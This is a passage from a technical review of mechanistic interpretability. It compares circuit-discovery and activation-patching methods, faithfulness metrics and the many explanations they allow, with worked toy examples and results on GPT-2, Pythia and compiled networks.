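| EAP with resampling | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 |
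| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The methods rank very differently in the two columns. Exact edge patching has the best CMD and the worst AUROC. Information flow routes, which compares vectors without intervening on the model, ties with EAP-IG on inputs at finding known edges, but its circuits in GPT-2 small are far less faithful. The columns come from different networks, so they don't strictly conflict, but a method that produces faithful circuits in one model may rank the edges badly in another.

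The random scores came out at 0.44 when they should average 0.5. With this much noise from a single small network, the differences between 0.71 and 0.78 mean little. The gap between 0.81 and 0.28 is too large to dismiss as noise.

A score of 0.28 is also worse than guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest the same two causes as for exact patching's poor result on Qwen: they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each edge separately. Too few examples would add noise, which pulls a score towards 0.5 but not below it. Testing edges separately could push the score lower, because redundant edges in the circuit would score near zero and rank below edges outside it that have small effects. The learned mask, which ablates many edges at once, avoids this problem and scored 0.74.

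### Why compiled networks are easy cases

An attribution method that succeeds on a compiled network may not succeed on a language model. Compiled networks mostly lack interaction effects, in which a component's score depends on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interaction in all 129 compiled Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository. In 99 of them, it was zero to within 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

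Noising and denoising agree because each variable has its own subspace and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In the program that counts "x" tokens, patching the marks changes only the averages, and the averaging step uses no other variable that differs between two texts of equal length. The patch therefore has the same effect whichever text the rest of the network is processing.

Interaction can arise only when an operation combines the patched variable with something else that the corruption changes. Suppose a program outputs 1 if a text has more x's than y's, and 0 otherwise. The clean text has two x's and no y's, and the corrupted text has no x's and two y's. Restoring the count of x's in the corrupted run makes the comparison 2 against 2, so the output stays at 0. Corrupting that count in the clean run makes the comparison 0 against 0, so the output falls from 1 to 0.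 Denoising therefore has an effect of 0 and noising has an effect of 1, so the interaction is +1.

In a language model, by contrast, many signals overlap in the residual stream, and layer normalisation rescales them together. Noising and denoising can rank the model's attention heads very differently, as they did in GPT-2, but they give the same scores in the 99 compiled programs. Those programs therefore can't be used to test whether a method handles redundant components or components that only work together. InterpBench's trained networks may be a harder test, since nothing forces their variables into separate subspaces, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured only the compiled networks.

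### Two circuits that both pass

Scoring a method against a known circuit assumes that only the builder's circuit is correct. But the usual tests can fail to single out one circuit, as in the two-node example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, introduced in the first section. The nodes compute $A = X$ and $B = X$, and the output is $Y = A \text{ OR } B$, so either node alone is a faithful circuit when the other is set to 0.

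Requiring the smallest faithful circuit rules out $\{A, B\}$ but leaves $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ tied. No simplicity criterion can break this tie, because swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the model unchanged, so any rule that treats the two nodes alike must score them equally.

Interventions on single nodes do break it. In the table, a circuit that contains the node being set recomputes its output, while a circuit without that node predicts no change.

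| | No intervention | $A$ set to 0 | $A$ set to 1 | $B$ set to 0 | $B$ set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | $X$ | $X$ | 1 | $X$ | 1 |
| $\{A\}$ | $X$ | 0 | 1 | $X$ | $X$ |
| $\{B\}$ | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ | 0 | 1 |
| $\{A, B\}$ | $X$ | $X$ | 1 | $X$ | 1 |

Only $\{A, B\}$ matches the model in every column, yet the search for a minimal circuit had eliminated it. The interventions that distinguish it from the other circuits are standard. Setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 is ordinary denoising, with $X = 1$ as the clean input. Patching experiments therefore already produce the necessary data, if researchers use them to check a circuit's predictions as well as to rank its parts.

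The tie also depends on the type of ablation. If $B$ takes its value from a run with $X = 1$ while the input is 0, the circuit $\{A\}$ wrongly outputs 1. Resampling would therefore rule out the one-node circuits if it drew from both kinds of input, but not if it drew only from runs with $X = 0$, as in an experiment where the corrupted prompt always lacks the behaviour.

In a larger network, a redundant pathway may take over only in some contexts, and researchers don't know beforehand which interventions would reveal it. Adding interventions to the test can shrink but never enlarge the set of circuits that pass perfectly, and several may still remain. In that case, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report the whole set, not just one circuit.

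### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues counted how many explanations pass the field's tests in networks small enough to check exhaustively. They searched in two ways through one network that has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

The first search began with circuits. It ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 with perfect accuracy. It then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

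The second search started with two algorithms, each a logical formula for XOR. It looked for groups of neurons that might hold each formula's intermediate values and tested these placements with interchange interventions. Both formulas passed with perfect scores, in 159 different placements altogether. In another network of the same size, a search through all 56 formulas up to a fixed depth found four that passed.

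When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation from the circuit-first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one from the algorithm-first search.

The larger counts overstate the disagreement. Some interpretations of the same circuit differ only in a gate's output for a combination of inputs that the earlier gates never produce. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so perfect accuracy is easy to reach. Running a subnetwork on its own amounts to zero-ablating the rest of the network, so some of the 85 circuits would probably fail under resampling. However, when Méloux and colleagues varied the size of the network, they skipped circuits that kept more than about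 70% of the components, which lowers the count.

The results of the second search are harder to dismiss because interchange interventions are a stricter test than accuracy. These interventions resolve the ambiguity in the OR example, but in this search several formulas passed the test.

It isn't clear how far this applies to language models. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity for alternatives. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They searched only those layers, which were as small as the toy networks, because the rest was too large to enumerate.

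Méloux and colleagues do not insist that an explanation be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept several. For those who want a single answer, they suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. InterpBench's strict training is a step toward meeting these criteria, because it discourages parts outside the intended circuit from affecting the output.

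### Circuits with proofs

A circuit that passes every test on sampled inputs may still fail on slightly different ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, address this with neural network verification, which proves that a network's output stays within bounds for every input in a region. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier then proves that the two outputs don't differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in that region.

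They tested this on small image-recognition networks of the kind used in an annual verification competition. The circuits consisted of neurons in the networks for handwritten digits and convolutional filters, which detect local patterns, in the networks for the other datasets. The table compares pruning with sampled inputs against pruning with a proof at every step.

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, proved | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
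|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Runway views (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The proved circuits hold across the whole region by construction and are only slightly larger, but they took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long to find.

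A second guarantee, for ablation, requires the circuit to match the model whenever the excluded parts take values that they produce on some input in the region. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this standard in only 33% to 63% of cases. Both one-node circuits in the OR example would also fail it, because $B$ can be 1 on another input while $X$ is 0. Finding circuits with this guarantee took up to 90 minutes each on average.

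Hadad and colleagues also show why pruning one component at a time, as ACDC does with edges, can miss the smallest circuit. Their example has two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six nodes whose XOR is the output. The first node holds $x_2$, the second and third each hold $x_1$, the fourth and fifth each hold $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, and the sixth holds $x_2$ XOR $x_2$.

The second and third nodes cancel, as do the fourth and fifth, and the sixth is always 0. The output is therefore $x_2$, and the first node alone is a perfect circuit. Greedy pruning never finds this circuit. It can delete the sixth node, but deleting any one of the other five changes the output, so it stops with five nodes whatever order it tries. To go further, it would have to delete both nodes of a cancelling pair at once. The second and fourth nodes also form a perfect circuit, since $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. Removing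 either node from this circuit changes its output, and neither node is in the smallest circuit.

If adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, greedy pruning always ends with a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed without making it unfaithful. Circuits in language models don't reliably meet this condition. For example, Wang and colleagues' 26-head IOI circuit contains every head in their simplified circuit but was less faithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds if a circuit must satisfy both of their guarantees. Their proof assumes that the region used for ablation includes the region of inputs and that any mixture of the network's reachable activations is also reachable.

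Even then, a different circuit might be smaller. To find the minimum, Hadad and colleagues look for groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one member. The smallest set that includes a member of every such group is the smallest possible circuit. Finding this set is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, though modern solvers often find it. They limited the search to groups of up to three components, which gives a lower bound on the circuit's size. Some of the greedily pruned circuits matched this bound, which proves that they are as small as possible.

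For a network with $n$ components, one greedy pass needs $n$ proofs, and repeating the passes until no single component can be deleted can take on the order of $n^2$ proofs. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, $n^2$ would be about a billion. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

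## The same task analysed under thousands of settings

Researchers have no such proofs for language models, so they test circuits on sampled prompts. For each test, they must choose what to put in place of the removed parts, how to corrupt the prompt, how to measure the output, and how large the circuit may be. Published work supports several options for each choice, so two careful researchers can study the same task in the same model and report different circuits. Researchers also disagree about whether such circuits are different explanations or different samples of one computation.

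### How faithfulness depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared ways of measuring faithfulness and found that scores changed with the type of ablation, whether the test removed whole components or single edges, and the token positions at which it removed them. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit. One reason is that resampling the rest of the model preserves whatever the two prompts have in common, whereas zero ablation removes that too, so the circuit has to work without it.

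Testing a circuit as a set of components instead of a set of edges can greatly change the result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a set of edges in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model that reached about 12% accuracy on a copying task when everything else was ablated. Keeping every outgoing connection of the components where these edges start raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. Many studies use this more lenient test, in which the circuit's score includes the effect of connections that the search never selected.

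Geng and colleagues show how the type of ablation and the metric together affect comparisons between circuits. They ran ACDC 30 times on the IOI task and compared each resulting circuit with the one Wang and colleagues had found by hand, with every circuit at 963 edges. On held-out prompts, the hand-found circuit gave the same answer as the intact model 99% of the time, compared with an average of 94.7% for the ACDC circuits. The table shows how many of the 30 comparisons favoured the circuit that did worse on those prompts.

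| Faithfulness metric | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Logit difference | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Probability difference | 0 | 0 | 30 |

With mean ablation, a researcher would always choose the ACDC circuit using KL divergence and never choose it using logit difference. With zero ablation, the choices would be reversed. The resampling column has an advantage because the held-out test also used resampling.

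### One task, 15,840 settings

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much analysis choices change the final description of a model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale argues that a circuit is useful as documentation only if a second analyst with the same model and tools would report a compatible result.

The study used GPT-2 small and the IOI task, and varied seven choices: the search method, the type of ablation, the source of corrupted prompts, the metric, the threshold that sets the circuit's size, the prompt variant and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. Mahale preregistered an analysis plan with 18,480 combinations of these choices. One of the seven search methods crashed on the IOI task, which left 15,840 combinations.

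No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these settings, which left 7,561 with a result. The threshold excluded 78% of the settings that used sufficiency as the metric, but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which scores a circuit by how much damage removing it does. As a result, comprehensiveness accounted for just over half of the surviving circuits, although only a quarter of the original settings used it.

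Mahale compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either one. The median was 4%, and only 1% of pairs scored above 80%. Much of the low overlap comes from differences in size, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges. A 10-edge circuit contained in a 10,000-edge one scores only 0.1%. Mahale's counts imply that in nearly half of all pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, which limits their score to 4% at most. Researchers who agreed on a size would probably find more similar circuits than the median suggests.

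A short program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file. The statement said whether the behaviour came mainly from early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. If $n_c$ settings give statement $c$ and $N$ is the number of settings, the chance that two different settings disagree is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

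The two settings in a pair produced different statements 73.2% of the time. With nine possible statements, the maximum is about 89%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of settings, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. Even the loosest standard Mahale considered would require 80% of settings to produce the same statement. Moving the boundaries between size classes changed the rate of disagreement only slightly, to between 70% and 77%. When the statement named only the layers, 57.3% of pairs still differed.

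Mahale next held one choice fixed at a time. Fixing the metric lowered the disagreement to 59.4%, while fixing any other single choice left it above 70%. But a standard protocol would fix several choices at once. The combination of ablation type and corrupted prompts accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, so fixing both might help much more than fixing either alone.

Circuit size itself had the largest effect on disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, disagreement fell to 27.5%, or 27.1% for statements that named only the layers. This average includes 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which all produced the same statement, probably because circuits that large include nearly every component. Among circuits of up to 2,000 edges, which a person has some hope of understanding, about 45% of equal-sized pairs disagreed, based on Mahale's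 figures.

Mahale also drew random sets of edges for comparison. With all sizes pooled, the random circuits disagreed in 67.7% of pairs, slightly less often than the discovered ones. This pooled comparison is misleading because random sets of 1,000 or more edges touch all 156 components and always give the same statement. At equal size, random circuits disagreed in 42.3% of pairs and discovered ones in 27.5%, so the search methods pick up something real about the model. The advantage comes from circuits of up to 200 edges. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the random circuits still agreed more often, for the same reason.

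These results all come from one small model and one task. Larger models have more components, and Mahale doesn't predict whether that would raise or lower the disagreement. A replication on Pythia-160M is planned but has not yet been run.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Disagreement between settings matters more because faithfulness scores don't seem to reliably pick out the better circuit. Geng and colleagues found misranking rates of 13.2% to 24.4% for equally sized circuits from automated searches. An uninformative score would be wrong about half the time, so the scores do help. For circuits from EAP-IG, however, the rate rose from 24.4% to 46.2% when the researchers scored them with mean ablation instead of resampling.

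The search methods can't be the only cause. Under resampling, faithfulness also misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of circuits that the researchers made by swapping up to 75% of the parts of published ones.

Most of the errors under resampling were small. Each test used 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one changed answer moves the result by a third of a percentage point. Among the misranked pairs from automated searches in pretrained models, the median loss was 0.67 points, or two answers in 300. Only 36 of 959 pairs lost five points or more. Many of these pairs are so close that another 100 prompts might reverse their order. Large errors were more common under zero ablation, where 506 of 2,192 misranked pairs lost at least five points.

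The two measures can also disagree when both are correct, because KL divergence compares the full output probabilities while the held-out test compares only the top answers. Suppose the intact model always gives the right name a probability of 0.9 and the wrong name 0.1. Circuit A gives 0.51 and 0.49 on every prompt. Circuit B matches the model exactly on 99 prompts out of 100 and reverses the two probabilities on the last. Circuit A has the same top answer as the model on every prompt and B on only 99% of them, but the average KL divergence is about 0.35 for A and 0.02 for B, and most people would call B the better copy.

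Geng and colleagues accept that the measures need not agree. They repeated the analysis with other scores, but changing the metric did not solve the problem. On circuits from automated searches in pretrained models, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference had similar error rates under resampling, between 16.4% and 18.0%. Across all types of ablation, the worse circuit scored better on all three metrics in 8.5% of comparisons.

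The held-out test also resamples the rest of the model, so "worse" here means worse under that resampling. Ten InterpBench networks with known circuits provide some evidence that the test is reasonable. In these networks, the correct circuit matched the model's answers 97% to 100% of the time, and the match generally declined as the researchers replaced more of the circuit.

Geng and colleagues blame the misranking on context distortion, since ablation changes a circuit's inputs. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness misranked on two separate sets of prompts, restored some of the ablated connections to their values in the intact model, and checked whether KL divergence then ranked the better circuit first. It did for 96 pairs. For 60 of those, restoring the connections into about 5% of the components eligible for repair, often just one, was enough.

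This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair and counted a success if any set reversed the ranking on both groups of prompts. If restoring a random set had an even chance of changing the order of two similar circuits, ten tries would produce at least one reversal more than 99% of the time. The second group of prompts rules out sets that worked only by luck on the first, but it doesn't correct for the number of tries. The study didn't run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how many became wrong, which would have been a useful matched control. It does show that a few signals from outside a circuit can determine which of two circuits scores higher.

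### Whether different circuits mean different computations

Exhaustive searches of small networks had already found many circuits that pass the usual tests. Researchers disagree about what it means to find many circuits in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation. Mahale finds that the circuits in the IOI study are "functionally uncorrelated". Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that a model performs a task through many distinct mechanisms at once. The three studies produced their circuits in very different ways.

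| Study | Why the circuits differ | Values given to removed edges | Overlap (Jaccard index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Rarer or commoner words in the prompts, and repeated searches | Mostly from corrupted prompts | Averages of 37% to 80% |
| Mahale | Different methods and settings | Seven types | Median of 4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Random starting points and a penalty for overlap | Mostly zero | 4.1% for the main pair |

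The first study changed only the input. Its main task was to continue a repeated sequence, as in "A B C D … A B C", where the answer is "D". The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a mixed group. They ran ACDC three times on each of the five groups in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits from the same band overlapped only 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points more than circuits from different bands.

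Repeated searches on the same band also found different edges. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches. But a circuit found in one search was about as accurate on the test prompts of another, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five groups closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all five and the full circuits. This suggests that the circuits share a common computation, and that ACDC can keep somewhat different edges and still capture it.

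To test whether the remaining differences had a purpose, the researchers started with the edges common to all five groups and added edges labelled as specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, so the added edges evidently weren't specialised for one band. But the gain is as large as the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit, even though the paper reports that edges found in only one group contribute almost nothing. The added set therefore probably included edges shared by several bands, which makes the good transfer less surprising.

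As a control, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention and recall on MLP layers. ACDC circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with the 14% expected from their sizes, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and transferred almost perfectly. This control makes the study more convincing because it shows that the method can detect different mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

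Mahale used a measure from this same study to argue for the opposite conclusion. For each pair of circuits, it records how often they are both right or both wrong on the same prompt. Mahale found agreement of 60.3%, but some agreement is expected by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale found a kappa of 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

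The conclusion is too strong for circuits at either end of the range. Accuracy varied with size from 51% to 95%, and guessing between the two names would give 50%. Circuits near the bottom hardly perform the task, so little agreement is expected between their answers. They could still enter the study because comprehensiveness measures how much damage removing a circuit causes, not how well it performs the task alone. Near the top, two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts would agree on 90.5% of them even if their errors were unrelated ($0.95^2 + 0.05^2$). They make so few mistakes that a low kappa reveals little about how they reach the right answers.

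The same arithmetic weakens an opposing claim. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, and takes this as a sign that they function alike. But those circuits were about 88% to 96% accurate, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. On this measure, the two studies hardly conflict. Neither shows that accurate circuits make the same mistakes or that they compute their correct answers differently.

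The researchers also swapped internal states between prompts from different bands, and the four larger models then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. The swaps worked best in late layers, where the residual stream may already contain the answer. A successful swap there shows that the answer has the same format in every band, but not that the model computed it the same way.

The evidence that edges transfer is therefore the best support for a shared mechanism, but it concerns only one search method with fixed settings. Mahale's study supports the claim that the choice of settings changes what an analyst reports, which is compatible with a shared mechanism.

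### Two IOI circuits with almost nothing in common

Chen and colleagues searched for dissimilar circuits. Their method uses gradient descent to choose which edges to keep, with penalties for wrong answers, for keeping too many edges, and for leaving out edges that could perform the task without the circuit. After finding one circuit, it adds a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that shared only 96. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. Removing either circuit left the rest of the model with about 46% accuracy.

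Searches found different circuits even without the penalty. The circuits from 20 searches that differed only in their random starting points had just 20 edges in common, compared with 11 for 20 searches with the penalty. For eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

Circuits overlapped much more when they had to meet a stricter goal. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning, another learned-mask method, on IOI with two goals. When a circuit only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When it had to match the full model's output probabilities, the figure rose to 34%. The type of ablation also mattered. Chen and colleagues varied the arbitrary order in which ACDC examines attention heads within each layer. The resulting circuits shared 174 of their combined 608 edges under resampling, but only 302 of 6,951 under zero ablation. Part of the variety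 therefore comes from setting an easy goal and from using zero ablation, which is an unusual test.

Their smallest circuit has three edges, from the word embeddings to the first MLP layer, from there to head L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. With everything else set to zero, the circuit is right 86.7% of the time. But L10H7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit in the intact model. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives nothing that could steer its attention, so it presumably attends to all words equally. It would then suppress "John" twice, because the name occurs twice, and "Mary" only once, so "Mary" would have the higher logit. If so, the circuit gives the right answer for a reason that has little to do with how the intact model uses this head.

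The three edges are jointly important in the full model. Removing any one of them left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. Their success in isolation is still a poor guide to what they normally do.

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that dissimilar circuits should be common. If edges' contributions to the final answer roughly add up, a circuit gives the right answer whenever its edges' total is large enough to put the right name ahead. A model with tens of thousands of edges has an enormous number of edge subsets, and many very different ones will have nearly the same total. Additivity is doubtful for IOI, where interactions between heads are large, but the experiments don't depend on it.

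The researchers conclude that the different circuits are all present and active during normal operation. In one sense this is true of any subset of edges, since every edge is active in the intact model. But they tested each circuit with the other edges switched off, which can't show that the intact model relies on it as a separate mechanism. The counting argument adds to the doubt, because if a large model contains a vast number of subsets that give the right answers, finding one is weak evidence that the model uses it as a unit. The study's firmer result is that high accuracy, small size and damage on removal don't together identify a single circuit.

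### Circuits on other versions of the prompt

If a circuit describes how a model performs a task, it should also work when the wording changes in ways that don't alter the task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, most circuits passed this test, but transfer sometimes worked better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common ones, but only 71.7% accurate in the other direction. The researchers attribute this to circuit size, since ACDC kept more edges for rare words. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, the circuits for rare words weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

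The researchers also shortened the prompt for Pythia-160M by removing the ten unrelated words between the original sequence and its repetition.

| Circuit found on | Accuracy on short prompts | Accuracy on standard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Standard prompts | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Full model | 88.4% | 98.7% |

The paper reports a transfer of 96.7%, which is the average ratio of each circuit's accuracy on the other kind of prompt to its accuracy on the kind it was found on. This average hides a difference in difficulty, because the full model does much better on the standard prompts. On standard prompts, the circuit found on short prompts was 12 points less accurate than the circuit found on standard ones, so it had captured most but not all of what the task needs.

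For IOI, even changing the names in the prompts can alter the result. Chen and colleagues ran EAP on prompts that differed only in their names, and the resulting circuits overlapped less as the edge limit rose. EAP is deterministic, so the names must have caused the difference. The researchers didn't test whether each circuit still worked with the other names, which would have shown whether the difference mattered.

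The order of the names matters more. In the usual example, "Mary and John … John gave an apple to", the repeated name comes second, but it can also come first, as in "John and Mary … John gave an apple to". When Chen and colleagues mixed both orders and excluded the three edges of their smallest circuit, their search found no circuit above 80% accuracy. When they searched on each order separately, they found small, accurate circuits without those edges, so the edges had seemed necessary only because one circuit had to handle both orders.

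Work by Franco and colleagues (2026), discussed in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, supports the same conclusion. They traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and found that the circuits fell into families that followed the prompt's template. The same name mover head could also carry different internal signals in different templates, so circuits that share a head may not share a computation. In Mahale's study, by contrast, fixing which of two prompt variants was used lowered disagreement only from 73.2% to 72.3%, though the study measured disagreement over a coarse statement about layers and size, not over the edges themselves.

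The transfer results may also overstate how much different prompts share. In the Pythia experiments, ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together. If the model uses the same connection at different positions for two kinds of prompt, the edge appears to be shared, and a circuit found on one kind will include the connection the other needs. The researchers found very small differences between bands in how the importance of shared edges was spread over positions, but we can't tell from the circuits whether these differences affect the computation.

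## Patching directions inside a component

One component can carry several variables, and replacing its whole output changes all of them at once. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position. To follow one variable, researchers patch a single direction in a component's activation, or a subspace spanned by several directions, and leave the rest unchanged. They usually find the direction by training it so that the patch produces the output they expect. The patch can produce that output through a pathway the model never uses on ordinary text. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether it matters.

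### Finding a direction that carries one variable

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes AND. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, and its two hidden neurons are

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose a researcher guesses that $h_1$ holds $x_1$. On the input (0, 1), $h_2$ is 0.94. Copying in $h_1 = 0.60$ from a run on (1, 1) gives a sum of 1.54, so the output stays "false". If $h_1$ held $x_1$, the output would have changed to "true".

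The guess fails because each neuron mixes the two inputs. Rotating the axes by 20° gives new coordinates that equal $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly, and swapping the first coordinate does change the answer to "true". Each variable has its own direction, but neither direction lines up with a neuron.

To patch one direction, let $v$ be a vector of length 1, and let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the component's activations on prompts A and B. Their projections on $v$ are $p_A = v^\top a_A$ and $p_B = v^\top a_B$. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

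$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

Everything at right angles to $v$ keeps its value from prompt B.

The right rotation is unknown in a real model, so Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. The researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables, then chooses a place in the network and a number of dimensions for each variable. DAS applies the interchange interventions described in the first section to those dimensions. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the network's output match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the two outputs match. A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions to use. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to Alpaca-7B.

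DAS found structure that patching neurons missed. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, DAS reached 100% accuracy for an algorithm that checks each pair separately, while a search over groups of neurons reached 60%.

Two other results from the same paper show that the score must be interpreted carefully. In a BERT language model, DAS found a subspace that scored 100% as a representation of whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A further search split this subspace almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so it stored the words rather than the relation between them. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. When the hidden layer was far larger than the input, DAS still found rotations that raised the score, which shows that with enough dimensions to search,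 it can exploit structure that did not come from training.

### How a patch can switch on a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a specific way for this to go wrong. It requires two directions at right angles. The disconnected direction takes different values on the two prompts, but nothing downstream depends on it. The dormant direction would change the output if its value changed, but its value is the same on both prompts. Patching along either one does nothing. The illusory direction lies halfway between them:

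$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

The projections on $v$ differ between the prompts because of the disconnected part. If that part differs by $d$, the patch adds

$$(p_A - p_B)\,v = \tfrac{d}{2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

The patch therefore moves the activation along the dormant direction too, and the output changes.

Their toy network copies a number $x$ to its output. Its three hidden neurons hold $x$, 0 and $x$. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, and the first has a weight of 0. The table shows patches from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$.

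| Patched | Hidden neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Neuron 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 together | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Only neuron 3 carries the number to the output on ordinary runs. Patching the halfway direction has the same effect on the output but does not change neuron 3. It works by setting neuron 2 to 2, although that neuron is 0 on every ordinary input.

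The same network can also be described with the axes for neurons 1 and 2 rotated by 45°. The halfway direction then adds $x$ to the output, and the perpendicular direction subtracts $x$. In this description, the network computes $x - x + x$, and the patch works by changing one of two terms that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading but find it implausible that trained models contain so many perfectly cancelling pairs.

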